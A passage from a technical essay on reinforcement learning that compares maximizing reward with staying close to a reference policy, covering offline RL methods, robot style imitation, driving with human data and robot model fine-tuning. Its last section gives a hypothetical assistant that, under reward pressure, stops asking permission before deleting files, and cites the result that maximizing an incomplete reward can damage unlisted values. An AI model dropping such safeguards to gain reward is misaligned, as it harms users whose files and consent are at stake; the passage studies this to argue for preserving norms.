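maximize E_s[Σ π(a|s) A(s, a)] subject to E_s[KL(π‖π_ref)] ≤ d

where the situations s come from the log. As with any KL budget, the solution is a tilted distribution, here one for each situation, with β as the budget's multiplier:

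π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

The next step is to fit a network π to this target by minimizing the forward KL, KL(π*‖π). Only one part of it depends on π, namely −Σ π*(a|s) log π(a|s). Substituting the formula for π* turns this sum into an average over logged actions, so the network should

maximize E_log[exp(A(s, a)/β) · log π(a|s)]

AWR drops the factor 1/Z(s), which only changes how much each situation counts. The result is ordinary cloning with a weight on every example. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 2 gets a weight of 7.4, and one with an advantage of −2 gets 0.14. The original problem had reward as its objective, but the resulting algorithm only imitates the data, giving more weight to better actions.

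Peng and colleagues kept β fixed instead of adjusting it to hold the budget, and found that this worked well. They also capped the weights, because very large ones made training unstable. A cap of 20, for example, gives the same weight to all actions with advantages above 3β, so the target keeps those actions in their original proportions, as it did when the designer capped the scores in the three-reply example.

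### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a single cloning term to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints:

maximize E_log[λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)| over the log)

Here λ is the weight on value. It needs normalizing because actions lie between −1 and 1, which limits the cloning term, while Q grows with the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 cuts λ to a tenth and leaves the policy unchanged. With the default α = 2.5, a squared deviation of 1 cancels a gain in Q equal to 40% of the average value.

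The normalization doesn't correct for a constant added to every reward. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value. If the values averaged 100 before, λ halves and imitation counts for twice as much, although the ranking of the policies hasn't changed.

In Fujimoto and Gu's tests, values of α from 2 to 3 gave practically the same results, while 1 or 4 lowered the score on some tasks. But the default doesn't suit every task. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used α = 0.2 for tasks with two robot hands because it performed better. This gives imitation 12.5 times as much weight, relative to reward, as the default does.

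A penalty that protects against bad value estimates also limits improvement where the estimates are good. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with two-dimensional actions whose value is −‖a‖². The best action is (0, 0), but the logged actions are scattered around (2, 2). The average of |Q| over the log is 10, so the default α gives λ = 0.25, and the penalized objective is highest at (1.6, 1.6). Its value is −5.1, compared with −8 at (2, 2) and 0 at the best action. The paper's trained policies also stopped short of the best action. A value floor of −5.1 would have selected the same point, but a designer who trusted the value function could have set the floor higher.

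### Imitating good outcomes and guaranteeing improvement

Filtered cloning imitates only the trajectories with the highest total reward. This guarantees a minimum return for each imitated trajectory, but not for the trained policy. Suppose half of the log's trajectories take a bet that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other half decline it and receive 0.6. The best quarter consists entirely of winning bets, so a policy cloned from it always bets and earns 0.5 on average, less than the log's average of 0.55.

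Return-conditioned policies use the whole log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts each action from earlier situations and actions and the total reward still to come. After training, the operator enters the return they want. In the betting example, requesting a return of 1 also produces a policy that always bets and earns 0.5. The policy can earn less than the requested return because training doesn't require it to achieve that return.

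Safe policy improvement does impose a floor on performance. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) train a policy that is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the one that collected the data. Reward is still the objective, because if the objective were fidelity to the data-collecting policy, training would return that policy, which already meets the floor with zero divergence.

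The method copies the reference policy wherever the log contains too little evidence. Suppose the reference policy takes three actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time in some situation, and the log has too few examples of the third action to judge it. The new policy keeps the third action at 10% and can give the other 90% to whichever of the first two looks better.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces this rule with a budget in every situation:

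Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_ref(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s, a) measures how uncertain the estimate for an action is. Suppose it is 0.05 for two common actions and 0.5 for a rare one. A budget of 0.1 then lets the policy move all of its probability from one common action to the other, but only 18 percentage points from a common action to the rare one. This measure of fidelity fits the purpose of the constraint better than KL does, because moving probability between well-understood actions uses little of the budget. The paper also counts a policy as an improvement only if its expected return is at least as high as the reference's from every situation, not only on average.

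These methods require the reference policy, which is rarely known when people chose the actions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) prove that a guarantee still holds if the method estimates the reference from the logged data, and they report little loss of performance in tests. As with a KL budget, the guarantee is only relative to the reference's performance, which may be poor.

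### How data quality affects the comparison

Fujimoto and Gu tested five kinds of log from D4RL, a standard set of offline problems. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The table shows their results averaged over three simulated bodies. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the log instead of restricting the policy.

| Source of the log | Cloning | BRAC | CQL | TD3+BC |
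|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Partly trained policy | 26 | 49 | 46 | 74 |
| That policy's training history | 21 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 56 | 15 | 69 | 104 |
| Expert | 91 | 3 | 99 | 108 |

TD3+BC beats cloning by about 48 points on logs from a partly trained policy, with or without expert data added, but by only 17 on expert logs. No method does well on random logs. BRAC's scores come from earlier publications, so its settings may not have been the best for these logs. Still, BRAC scored 3 on expert data, so a method with reward as its objective can lose almost all the performance that simple imitation would have kept.

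A policy with a high average return can also fail badly in some runs. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy ten times and found that its worst run was often far below its average, even when the policy itself involved no randomness.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches in theory. Let C* be the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a situation and how often that pair occurs in the log. H is the effective number of steps in the task, S the number of situations and N the number of logged steps. If the total reward is at most 1, then, apart from constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

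Cloning: (C* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

Offline reinforcement learning: √(C* · S · H/N) + C* · S · H/N

For a task with 100 steps and 1,000 situations, and a log of 10 million steps, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline learning if the log comes from the best policy (C* = 1). If C* is 1.01, the cloning bound rises to 0.51, while the offline learning bound stays at 0.11. More data can't reduce the first term of the cloning bound, because a clone also copies the log's mistakes. Filtering the log can bring C* closer to 1, but it leaves fewer examples to learn from.

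Offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning even with expert data if only a few situations require precision. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways but has to grasp it carefully. With rewards, the robot can learn that many approaches are good enough, whereas cloning trains it to reproduce the expert's. Copying the expert's approach is useful only if the designer cares how the arm moves as well as whether the grasp succeeds.

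Kumar and colleagues then tested CQL on simulated manipulation tasks, using equally large logs from a scripted expert and from a noisy version of that expert that sometimes failed.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | Tuned CQL, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33% | 52% | 92% |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| Move an object away, open a drawer and grasp | 15% | 24% | 86% |

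The worse demonstrations produced much better policies. From failures labeled with rewards, the agent learns what to avoid and gains experience outside the expert's usual path, while a cloned policy would learn to repeat the failures.

On human demonstrations, the two approaches were much closer. Tuned CQL scored 78% at hammering, compared with 71% for cloning, 79% compared with 86% at opening a door, and 74% compared with 73% at manipulating a pen. Across all 11 comparisons on expert data, CQL beat cloning eight times with tuning but only once without it. The tuning used no new interaction with the environment.

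### From a value function to a policy

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested how much performance depends on the method used to turn values into actions. They trained a value function and derived policies from it in three ways: AWR; DDPG+BC, which, like TD3+BC, follows the gradient of the value function and adds a cloning term; and best-of-n, which samples actions from a cloned policy and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

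In 15,488 runs, DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. When trained on logs from policies that explored widely, a simulated walker scored 191 with DDPG+BC, 140 with best-of-n and 99 with AWR. AWR was ahead only in one version of a manipulation task with camera images, by 23 to 20. Best-of-n did better than both in one maze task.

Park and colleagues suggest three reasons for AWR's weakness:

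- AWR's actions stay within the range of the logged actions, while DDPG+BC can move slightly beyond it towards higher values.
- A few examples can dominate training. An example with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e².
- All of AWR's weights are positive, so a large network can memorize every logged action, good or bad, which amounts to unweighted cloning.

AWR and DDPG+BC both make reward the objective, yet the choice between them affects results more than the choice between many competing value functions. Researchers comparing reward as the objective with imitation as the objective could therefore easily mistake an effect of the training algorithm for an effect of the objective.

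They also varied the noise in the expert's actions when recording logs. Noisier logs covered more situations and generally led to better policies, even though the actions were worse. When policies continued training online, their actions improved in the situations they encountered themselves but often not in the logged ones. This points to a limitation of constraints such as AWR's KL budget, which averages over logged situations and doesn't directly control behaviour elsewhere.

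### Flow and diffusion policies

The squared error in TD3+BC assumes that each situation has one typical action. If drivers avoid an obstacle by steering left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half, the action with the smallest average squared error is 0, which means driving straight into the obstacle.

Flow and diffusion policies avoid this problem. They generate actions the way the previous section's image models generate images, so they can represent both left and right. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that diffusion policies commonly use the same objective as before, estimated value plus a cloning term. Training is slow because the policy and the value function both need sampled actions, and each action takes many steps to generate. The paper's method generates an action in one step. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026)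 describes Flow Q-learning as fitting a flow model to the log and then training a one-step policy on improved actions.

*Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) uses the standard KL penalty with a flow model as the reference. The optimal policy is the tilted distribution with Q as the reward, and taking the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the action gives

∇ log π*(a|s) = ∇ log π_ref(a|s) + ∇Q(s, a)/β

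One term points towards actions common in the log, and the other towards actions with higher value. If steering left has a value 1 higher than steering right and β = 1, the optimal policy steers left 2.7 times as often as right, and driving straight stays rare. These methods represent the reference much more accurately, but reward is still the objective.

### Continuing online

Developers often train a policy offline and then let it continue learning from its own actions. Once online, the policy can try an action whose value it overestimates and correct the estimate, so the original reason for the constraint weakens. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains with TD3+BC offline and drops the behaviour-cloning term online because that term may hinder adaptation. A designer who also wanted to preserve the logged behaviour would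 have to keep it.

Weighted cloning relaxes the constraint without changing the objective. *AWAC* (2020), designed for the transition from offline to online training, uses nearly the same policy update as AWR, with a learned value function. Online training adds new experience to the dataset, so the reference gradually moves with the policy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that AWR and AWAC did significantly better than BEAR and BRAC when online training followed offline training on poor data.

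Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that online training should preserve the pretrained policy or the dataset, whichever is better, while leaving enough freedom to learn. If offline training has improved on a poor dataset, the pretrained policy is the better reference, since pulling it back towards the dataset could undo the improvement. If the dataset comes from an expert and the pretrained policy is worse, the dataset is the better reference. Their predictions agreed with the results in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite in 3.

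## Robots and driving: natural motion with a required level of task performance

In offline learning, policies are kept near the logged data mainly because value estimates are unreliable elsewhere. This reason mostly disappears when a robot practises in simulation, because it can try an action and see what happens. Developers who still want the robot to stay close to demonstrations usually care about how it moves. They want a legged robot to walk like an animal, or a car to drive as other drivers expect.

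The imitation-objective form suits this aim when the task is easy to score and has a natural minimum, such as following a commanded speed closely enough. Natural movement is much harder to specify as a reward. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes the behaviour such rewards produce as highly sensitive to the choice and weighting of reward terms. Wen and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with a task reward of 17 terms. Two measure whether the robot moves as commanded, and the rest discourage falls, jerky actions, sliding feet and other faults. The robot still moved less like a human when it trained on these terms alone than when it also had recordings to imitate.

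### Scoring resemblance to a demonstration

A KL divergence compares the probabilities of actions, but a recording of a dog contains only positions and speeds, not motor commands. Even if it included the dog's muscle signals, a robot couldn't use them. Robotics researchers therefore usually reward a robot for moving like the recorded animal, in one of two ways.

Motion tracking compares the robot with a recorded clip at every moment:

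r_style = exp(−Σ wᵢ (sᵢ − ŝᵢ)²)

Here sᵢ is a feature of the robot's state, such as a joint angle, ŝᵢ is its value in the clip, and wᵢ is a weight. A perfect match gives a reward of 1. If one joint with a weight of 2 is off by 0.5 and everything else matches, the reward is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The method needs a suitable clip for each moment, which is a problem if the robot has to walk sideways and the clips show only forward trotting.

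*AMP* (2021) introduced adversarial motion priors, which learn the style reward from a collection of clips. A second network, the discriminator D, looks at short transitions from one state to the next. It learns to output 1 for transitions from the clips and −1 for those from the policy. The policy earns

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²)

For an ideal discriminator, this reward depends only on how common a transition is in each source. A transition equally common in both earns 0.75, one ten times as common under the policy earns 0.17, and one ten times as common in the clips earns 0.99. The reward therefore encourages movements the policy makes too rarely. It measures fidelity by the states the robot passes through, like the penalties on visit frequencies that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. According to *RuN* (2025), some later systems replace the discriminator with a frozen generative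 model that supplies a reference movement during training.

Most developers add the style reward to the task reward with a fixed weight. *A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs* (2025) gives a weight of 5.0 to staying upright at each step and between 0.01 and 0.1 to each of five imitation terms, on the principle "Survive First, Imitate Later". These weights let the robot depart from the recorded walk to avoid a fall, but they don't guarantee any level of task performance.

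### A floor on task performance

Wen and colleagues' method, ConsMimic, replaces the fixed weight with a floor:

maximize V_style(π) subject to V_task(π) ≥ α · V_best

V_style and V_task are the expected discounted totals of the style and task rewards. V_best is the best task performance found so far, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

Nobody knows the best possible task performance in advance, so training begins with a warm-up that ignores the demonstrations. Once the policy has converged, its average task value becomes the first V_best. The method then adds the style reward and raises V_best whenever the policy does better. The floor never falls, so the policy has to keep most of any improvement in task performance that imitation brings.

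As in Moskovitz and colleagues' dialogue experiments, dual ascent adjusts a multiplier, and a sigmoid converts that multiplier into the weights on task and style. Separate networks estimate the task and style values, and the method normalizes both advantages before combining them.

Unlike a fixed floor, a relative floor adjusts when task rewards are rescaled, because multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies V_best by 10. But adding a constant to every policy's value can change which policies meet the floor. If the best value is 10 and α is 0.9, the floor is 9. Adding 90 to every value raises the best to 100 and the floor to 90, which even a policy with an original value of 0 would meet. If penalties make the best value −10, the floor is −9, which no policy found so far has reached.

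Wen and colleagues argue that the floor stays feasible because V_best reflects performance the policy has already achieved. This is only approximately true, since V_best is the highest of many noisy estimates. If each estimate is independently off by about 1%, the highest of 1,000 is about 3% too high. To leave room for that error, α has to be below 1, and 0.9 is low enough.

### Tests on three robots

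Wen and colleagues tested ConsMimic on six simulated tasks with demonstrations that did not fully fit the task. A robot arm had to reach a target directly, but its demonstrations followed a wavy path. A four-legged robot had to walk forward or sideways, but its demonstrations mostly showed forward trotting. A humanoid had to walk on flat ground, stairs and stepping stones, using demonstrations of human motion recorded only on flat ground. They compared ConsMimic with policies that gave style a fixed 0, 0.2 or 0.5 of the total weight, using five random seeds. An imitation score measured the distance between the robot's path and the demonstration, allowing for differences in timing.

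ConsMimic's task rewards were close to those of the policy trained on the task alone. It had higher imitation scores than every baseline that could do the tasks. Only the policy trained with a share of 0.5 imitated more closely, but it failed on the stairs and stepping stones.

The discriminator also caused the humanoid to repeat only part of the walking cycle. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring a mirror image of each movement as well and averaging the two scores. The humanoid's symmetry score (maximum 1) rose from 0.78 to 0.81 on flat ground, from 0.74 to 0.81 on stairs and from 0.64 to 0.72 on stepping stones.

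These results are good evidence that adjusting the weight during training is better than guessing it, but weaker evidence for making imitation the objective. In theory, a fixed weight can give the same trade-off as the floor on task performance, and the experiments tried only two non-zero weights. Some of the advantage may come from the warm-up, since a heavy imitation weight from the start can stop a robot from learning the task at all. No baseline maximized task reward while limiting how far the style could depart from the demonstrations. That comparison would keep the adaptive multiplier and change only which quantity is the objective.

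*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) comes closer to this missing arrangement. Its method maximizes task reward subject to limits on how abruptly the upper and lower body may move at each step, and a real humanoid robot walked over varied terrain using the resulting policy. But a designer can specify smoothness directly, so the method needs no demonstrations.

### The effect of α

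Wen and colleagues varied α only for the robot arm. At α = 1.0, the arm ignored the demonstration and moved straight to the target. At 0.9, it kept some of the wavy motion and still performed the task well. At 0.8, it fully reproduced the demonstrated style and still met the required level of task performance.

The result at 0.8 suggests that the floor had little or no effect. If so, lowering α further would have changed little. The useful range of α runs from the fraction of the best task value that imitation alone achieves to 1, just as a useful reward floor lies between the reference's average reward and the maximum. A designer can find the lower end by training on style alone and measuring the task value.

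The task value adds up tracking accuracy over time, so an α of 0.8 also doesn't mean that the arm succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The arm can use the allowance by taking a longer path on every attempt, and because the floor applies to an average, good attempts can make up for bad ones.

### The hardware test

The forward-walking policy also ran on a real four-legged robot without further training. The robot walked back and forth at 2 m/s for eight rounds.

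| Measure | Task reward only | ConsMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical work (J) | 1337 ± 515 | 1143 ± 450 |
| Time each foot spends in the air per step (s) | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.37 ± 0.04 |

Wen and colleagues present the 14.5% drop in mechanical work as a practical benefit, but the ranges overlap heavily. If the ± figures are standard deviations over eight rounds with each policy, the 194 J difference has a standard error of about 240 J and could easily be due to chance. Comparing matched rounds might be more informative, but the published averages don't allow it. The difference in foot-air time is nearly six standard errors, which is strong evidence that the gait changed. Neither measure directly shows how closely the robot resembled its demonstrations, and the demonstrations fitted forward walking better than they fitted this robot's other tasks.

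The required level of task performance also protects only what the task reward measures. Wen and colleagues note that their method doesn't separate useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones. If a recorded animal limps and the limp doesn't lower the task value, training still rewards the robot for copying it.

### Earlier reward floors in control

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) made robots move gently by minimizing control effort subject to a minimum reward. Policies trained only on a task often switch rapidly between extreme motor commands, which wastes energy and wears out hardware. Low effort is a simple kind of fidelity in which the reference is doing nothing. If commands are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, moving their mean from 0 to u gives a KL divergence of u²/(2σ²), which links the method to the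 control theory that KL penalties came from.

A simulated humanoid trained with a reward floor of 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, learned to stand with 80% less control effort than one trained with the original benchmark's fixed penalty. Its average reward was 0.96, compared with 0.95. When trained to walk, the humanoid slowed down until its reward was close to the floor, at 0.90 in the second half of each run, compared with 0.99 under the original reward. A faster walk requires a higher floor.

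Bohez and colleagues also ran an experiment in a realistic simulation of a small four-legged robot. They rewarded forward speed and penalized power use and collisions between the legs and body. They compared requiring a minimum speed of 0.5 m/s with putting fixed weights on the total penalty. They tested the fixed weights both with the full reward and with the reward clipped at 0.5 m/s, which left little incentive to go faster.

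| Setting | Full reward: speed, cost | Clipped reward: speed, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price 0.003 per watt | 0 m/s, 55 W | 0 m/s, 61 W |
| Price 0.001 | 1.25 m/s, 775 W | 0.63 m/s, 251 W |
| Price 0.0003 | 1.24 m/s, 1557 W | 0.63 m/s, 333 W |
| Price 0.0001 | 1.24 m/s, 1656 W | 0.76 m/s, 808 W |

With the speed floor, the robot moved at 0.55 m/s and used 143 W. With a power penalty of 0.003 per watt, that policy would have scored 0.55 − 0.003 · 143 ≈ 0.12 on the full-reward objective, while the policy that stood still scored about −0.16. So the fixed penalty didn't favour standing still. Training with a high penalty from the start got stuck at standing still, probably because early attempts at walking use a lot of power and cover little ground. The multiplier avoids this by concentrating training on speed until the robot reaches the floor. This supports the suspicion that ConsMimic's warm-up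 explains some of its advantage over fixed weights.

Bohez and colleagues also compared requiring a minimum average speed with requiring a minimum speed in every state. For the second requirement, a network learned a separate multiplier for each state. During training, the robot alternated between moving too slowly and too fast with a single multiplier, but stayed closer to the target speed and had slightly lower costs with separate ones.

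The same method was applied to a real robot arm, which had to reach a target while keeping the cube in its gripper visible to a camera. Here the task itself, reaching, was the objective, and visibility was the constraint because it had an obvious minimum, set at 95%. Training first concentrated on keeping the cube visible, then shifted about 80% of the weight to reaching.

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) uses a reward floor to find different ways of doing the same task. According to *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), the first policy maximizes only reward, and the others maximize their differences from one another while earning at least a fraction α of the first policy's reward, which must be positive. In one test, ten policies for a simulated walker each had to earn at least 90% of the first policy's reward. The policies met their floors in sets of different sizes, and lower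 floors allowed more diversity. ConsMimic uses the same kind of floor but maximizes resemblance to demonstrations instead of diversity.

### Driving: human data as the constraint

Research on driving mostly makes reward the objective. Reaching a destination without a crash is easy to score, as in the walking tasks. But an agent that learns by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars, can succeed while driving differently from people. Self-play doesn't particularly favor either side of the road, and the cars may pass each other closer than human reaction times would allow.

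Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They maximized a fixed sum:

E[total reward] + w · E_log[log π(a|s)]

The reward penalizes only closeness to other cars and to the road's edge. The second term is ordinary cloning. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover, and the reward dominates in others. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

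| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination was safest in the hardest scenes, but across all scenes it failed slightly more often than the better imitation method and covered less distance. The reward didn't include progress, and adding a small reward for it restored much of the distance with little loss of safety. In a sample of 40 failures from each of these two methods, seven of the combined policy's failures involved driving into another lane, while none of the imitation method's did. The sample is small, but the reward also didn't cover staying in lane, so only the cloning term encouraged it. Lu and colleagues suggest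 making safety an explicit constraint in future work, which could make imitation the objective.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving and used it as the reference in self-play. A small penalty for diverging from this reference reduced the average distance to the human drivers' paths from 1.32 to 0.54, while lowering the rate of reaching the goal by about 1 percentage point. The penalty helped most when a single agent drove among replays of human drivers, where it cut the agent's collision rate from 27% to 15% in 10,000 new scenes. The cloned policy drove poorly, reaching its goal in only 44% of these scenes, but it contained information about human behaviour that the reward lacked.

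*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea with about 60 years of simulated driving and compared the result with an imitation model trained on 52 days of human data. The table shows tests in which a single agent drives among replayed human drivers in new scenes. Realism is a standard score for how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic.

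| Measure | Self-play only | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | Imitation, 52 days of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Driving off the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Route completed | 100% | 99.8% | 88.5% |
| Realism | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

In 10,000 scenes, serious at-fault collisions (above 15 mph) fell from about 50 to about 1. But the human data slightly increased how often the car drove off the road, and the most realistic model wasn't the safest. The replayed drivers also can't react, and in 200 especially difficult scenes the rate of at-fault collisions was still 2.1% to 2.8%.

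The human data also slowed the agents down, from 38 steps per trip to 64. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that people want to arrive on time, not as early as possible, whereas discounted reward always favours an earlier arrival. With a discount of 0.99 per step, arriving at step 38 is worth 0.68 and arriving at step 64 is worth 0.53, a difference the penalty has to outweigh. A floor on the share of trips that end safely and on time would remove the incentive to hurry, but none of these driving experiments tried one.

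### Which penalty makes driving more human

Both of Cornelisse's experiments penalized the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used the usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref). Its reference was a large imitation model that observed the whole scene, while each agent observed only its surroundings. Realism was 0.710 with self-play alone, 0.716 with the paper's version of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method, 0.741 with SPACeR, and 0.766 with the best imitation model. SPACeR and Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method differed in the reference as well as the direction of the penalty, so these results don't show which direction is better.

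Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding each action by w · log π_ref(a), which might seem like another way to ask for human-like driving. For a single decision with a KL penalty β, the optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref(a)^(1 + w/β) · exp(r(a)/β)

The additional reward exaggerates the reference's preferences. If people turn left 60% of the time and right 40%, and both turns earn the same task reward, setting w = β makes the agent turn left 69% of the time. Without a KL penalty, it would always turn left. In the experiments, this reward alone gave a realism of 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.70 from the task reward by itself, and reduced the variety of actions. Using the KL penalty with the same reward for reaching the goal gave 0.73, and removing that reward while keeping the penalty raised it to 0.74.

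The quality of the reference mattered surprisingly little. A reference with a realism score of only 0.64 still produced agents that scored 0.73, so staying close to a model of human driving isn't the same as driving like a human. The score also has faults. An agent scores lower if it legally drives straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park, and higher if it reproduces collisions caused by sensor errors in the recordings.

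### Fine-tuning robot models with rewards

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly from demonstrations, and since 2025 many developers have trained them further on rewards for success. Demonstrations give the models their initial skill, but developers seldom need a robot to fold a shirt exactly as a person does, so they usually make reward the objective.

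Reinforcement learning can raise success rates substantially. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), it raised the average success rate on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The rate rose from 22% to 68% on the laptop task and from 33% to 83% on the cup task. *VLA-RL* (2025) reached an average of 81.0% on a set of simulated tasks, and its robots needed fewer steps as training went on.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their method starts from the problem of maximizing reward while staying close to a reference, which consists of human demonstrations and the robot's own earlier attempts. A value function estimates the advantage of every recorded action, and the model trains on all the actions, each labeled by whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. When the robot acts, the model always receives the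 positive label. An ideal model would then produce the reference distribution filtered to actions above the threshold. If 30% of actions passed, its divergence from the reference would be ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 nats per decision. The threshold replaces β in setting how far the policy moves from the reference.

The robot loses 1 unit of reward for each step and much more for a failure, so the reward favours speed as well as success. Practice on the real robots more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test that required a T-shirt's collar to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%.

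Amin and colleagues restarted each round from the pretrained model because they found that this helped prevent drift. The data still changed each round as the robots' attempts accumulated, so the reference changed too. They measured success and successful attempts per hour, but neither shows how closely the robots' motion still resembled their demonstrators'. Some departure from human motion was inevitable because the robots were meant to exceed human speed.

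Other methods limit the departure by restricting which movements the policy can make. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes DSRL, which raised one model's success rate from about 20% to nearly 100% without changing its weights. DSRL learns which random noise to feed into the model, so every movement is still one that the pretrained model can generate. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), Belli, Modugno and colleagues compressed a humanoid's imitation of human motion into a fixed set of codes that a frozen network turns into actions. New policies maximize task reward by choosing among the codes. Both methods work much as a support constraint does in offline learning, but neither controls how often the policy repeats the same movement.

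## What the trained policy keeps of the reference's values

People ask before deleting a colleague's files and turn down profitable plans they consider dishonest. Demonstrations by such people include both habits, which a reward for finished tasks or profit does not cover. This is a reason to make imitation the objective even where nobody cares about style and the reward is easy to measure.

### The argument from unstated values

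*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, when resources are limited, maximizing a reward that covers only some of the things people value can do unlimited damage to the rest.

Human behaviour reflects many things that such a reward omits, including some that nobody has thought to list. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) gives the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car should follow the convention that human drivers use, even if it has learned a different rule by practising against copies of itself. A designer who can't list all such norms has to assume that any change in behaviour might break one. Training should therefore choose the policy closest to the reference that achieves enough reward.

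For a pass/fail reward, a formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the change that the reward needs from the rest. Let a be the reference's pass rate and μ the policy's. Write π⁺ for the policy's distribution over passing outputs alone, π⁻ for its distribution over failing ones, and likewise for the reference. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = μ log(μ/a) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − a)) + μ KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1 − μ) KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻)

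The first two terms sum to the smallest divergence that can produce the pass rate μ. The last two measure changes in relative probability among outputs with the same reward, which don't affect the pass rate. In the earlier example of a policy that used only a tenth of the passing outputs, 1.76 of the 3.83 nats were needed to reach the pass rate, and the other 2.07 did not raise it.

### Norms that cost reward

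The last two terms are zero at the exact solution of any of the three problems. If the reference asks before deleting files in 95% of its passing outputs, the trained policy also asks in 95% of its passing outputs.

But following a norm often lowers reward. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for each finished job, minus 0.1 if it first asks the user for permission, because asking takes the user's time. The reference asks 95% of the time, so it averages 0.905. With a penalty of β = 0.02, the best policy asks only 11% of the time. With a reward floor of 0.9 instead, the policy stays the same as the reference, which already meets the floor. The argument is about cases like this, where training with the penalty weakens a norm to gain reward that nobody needed.

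The floor protects the norm only if the assistant can meet it while behaving cautiously. A floor of 0.99 forces the assistant to ask at most 10% of the time. A designer who knew that 0.9 was enough could also have raised β to 0.1, which would have kept the assistant asking 87% of the time, so the floor's main advantage is that it is easier to choose than β.

A norm can be lost even when the KL divergence is small. If only 1% of requests involve deleting files, an assistant could go from asking first on 95% of those requests to asking on only 5%. That adds 2.65 nats to the divergence on each of them, but only 0.027 nats on average across all requests. Similarly, dropping a minority view that the reference expresses in 10% of its answers to a question adds only 0.11 nats.

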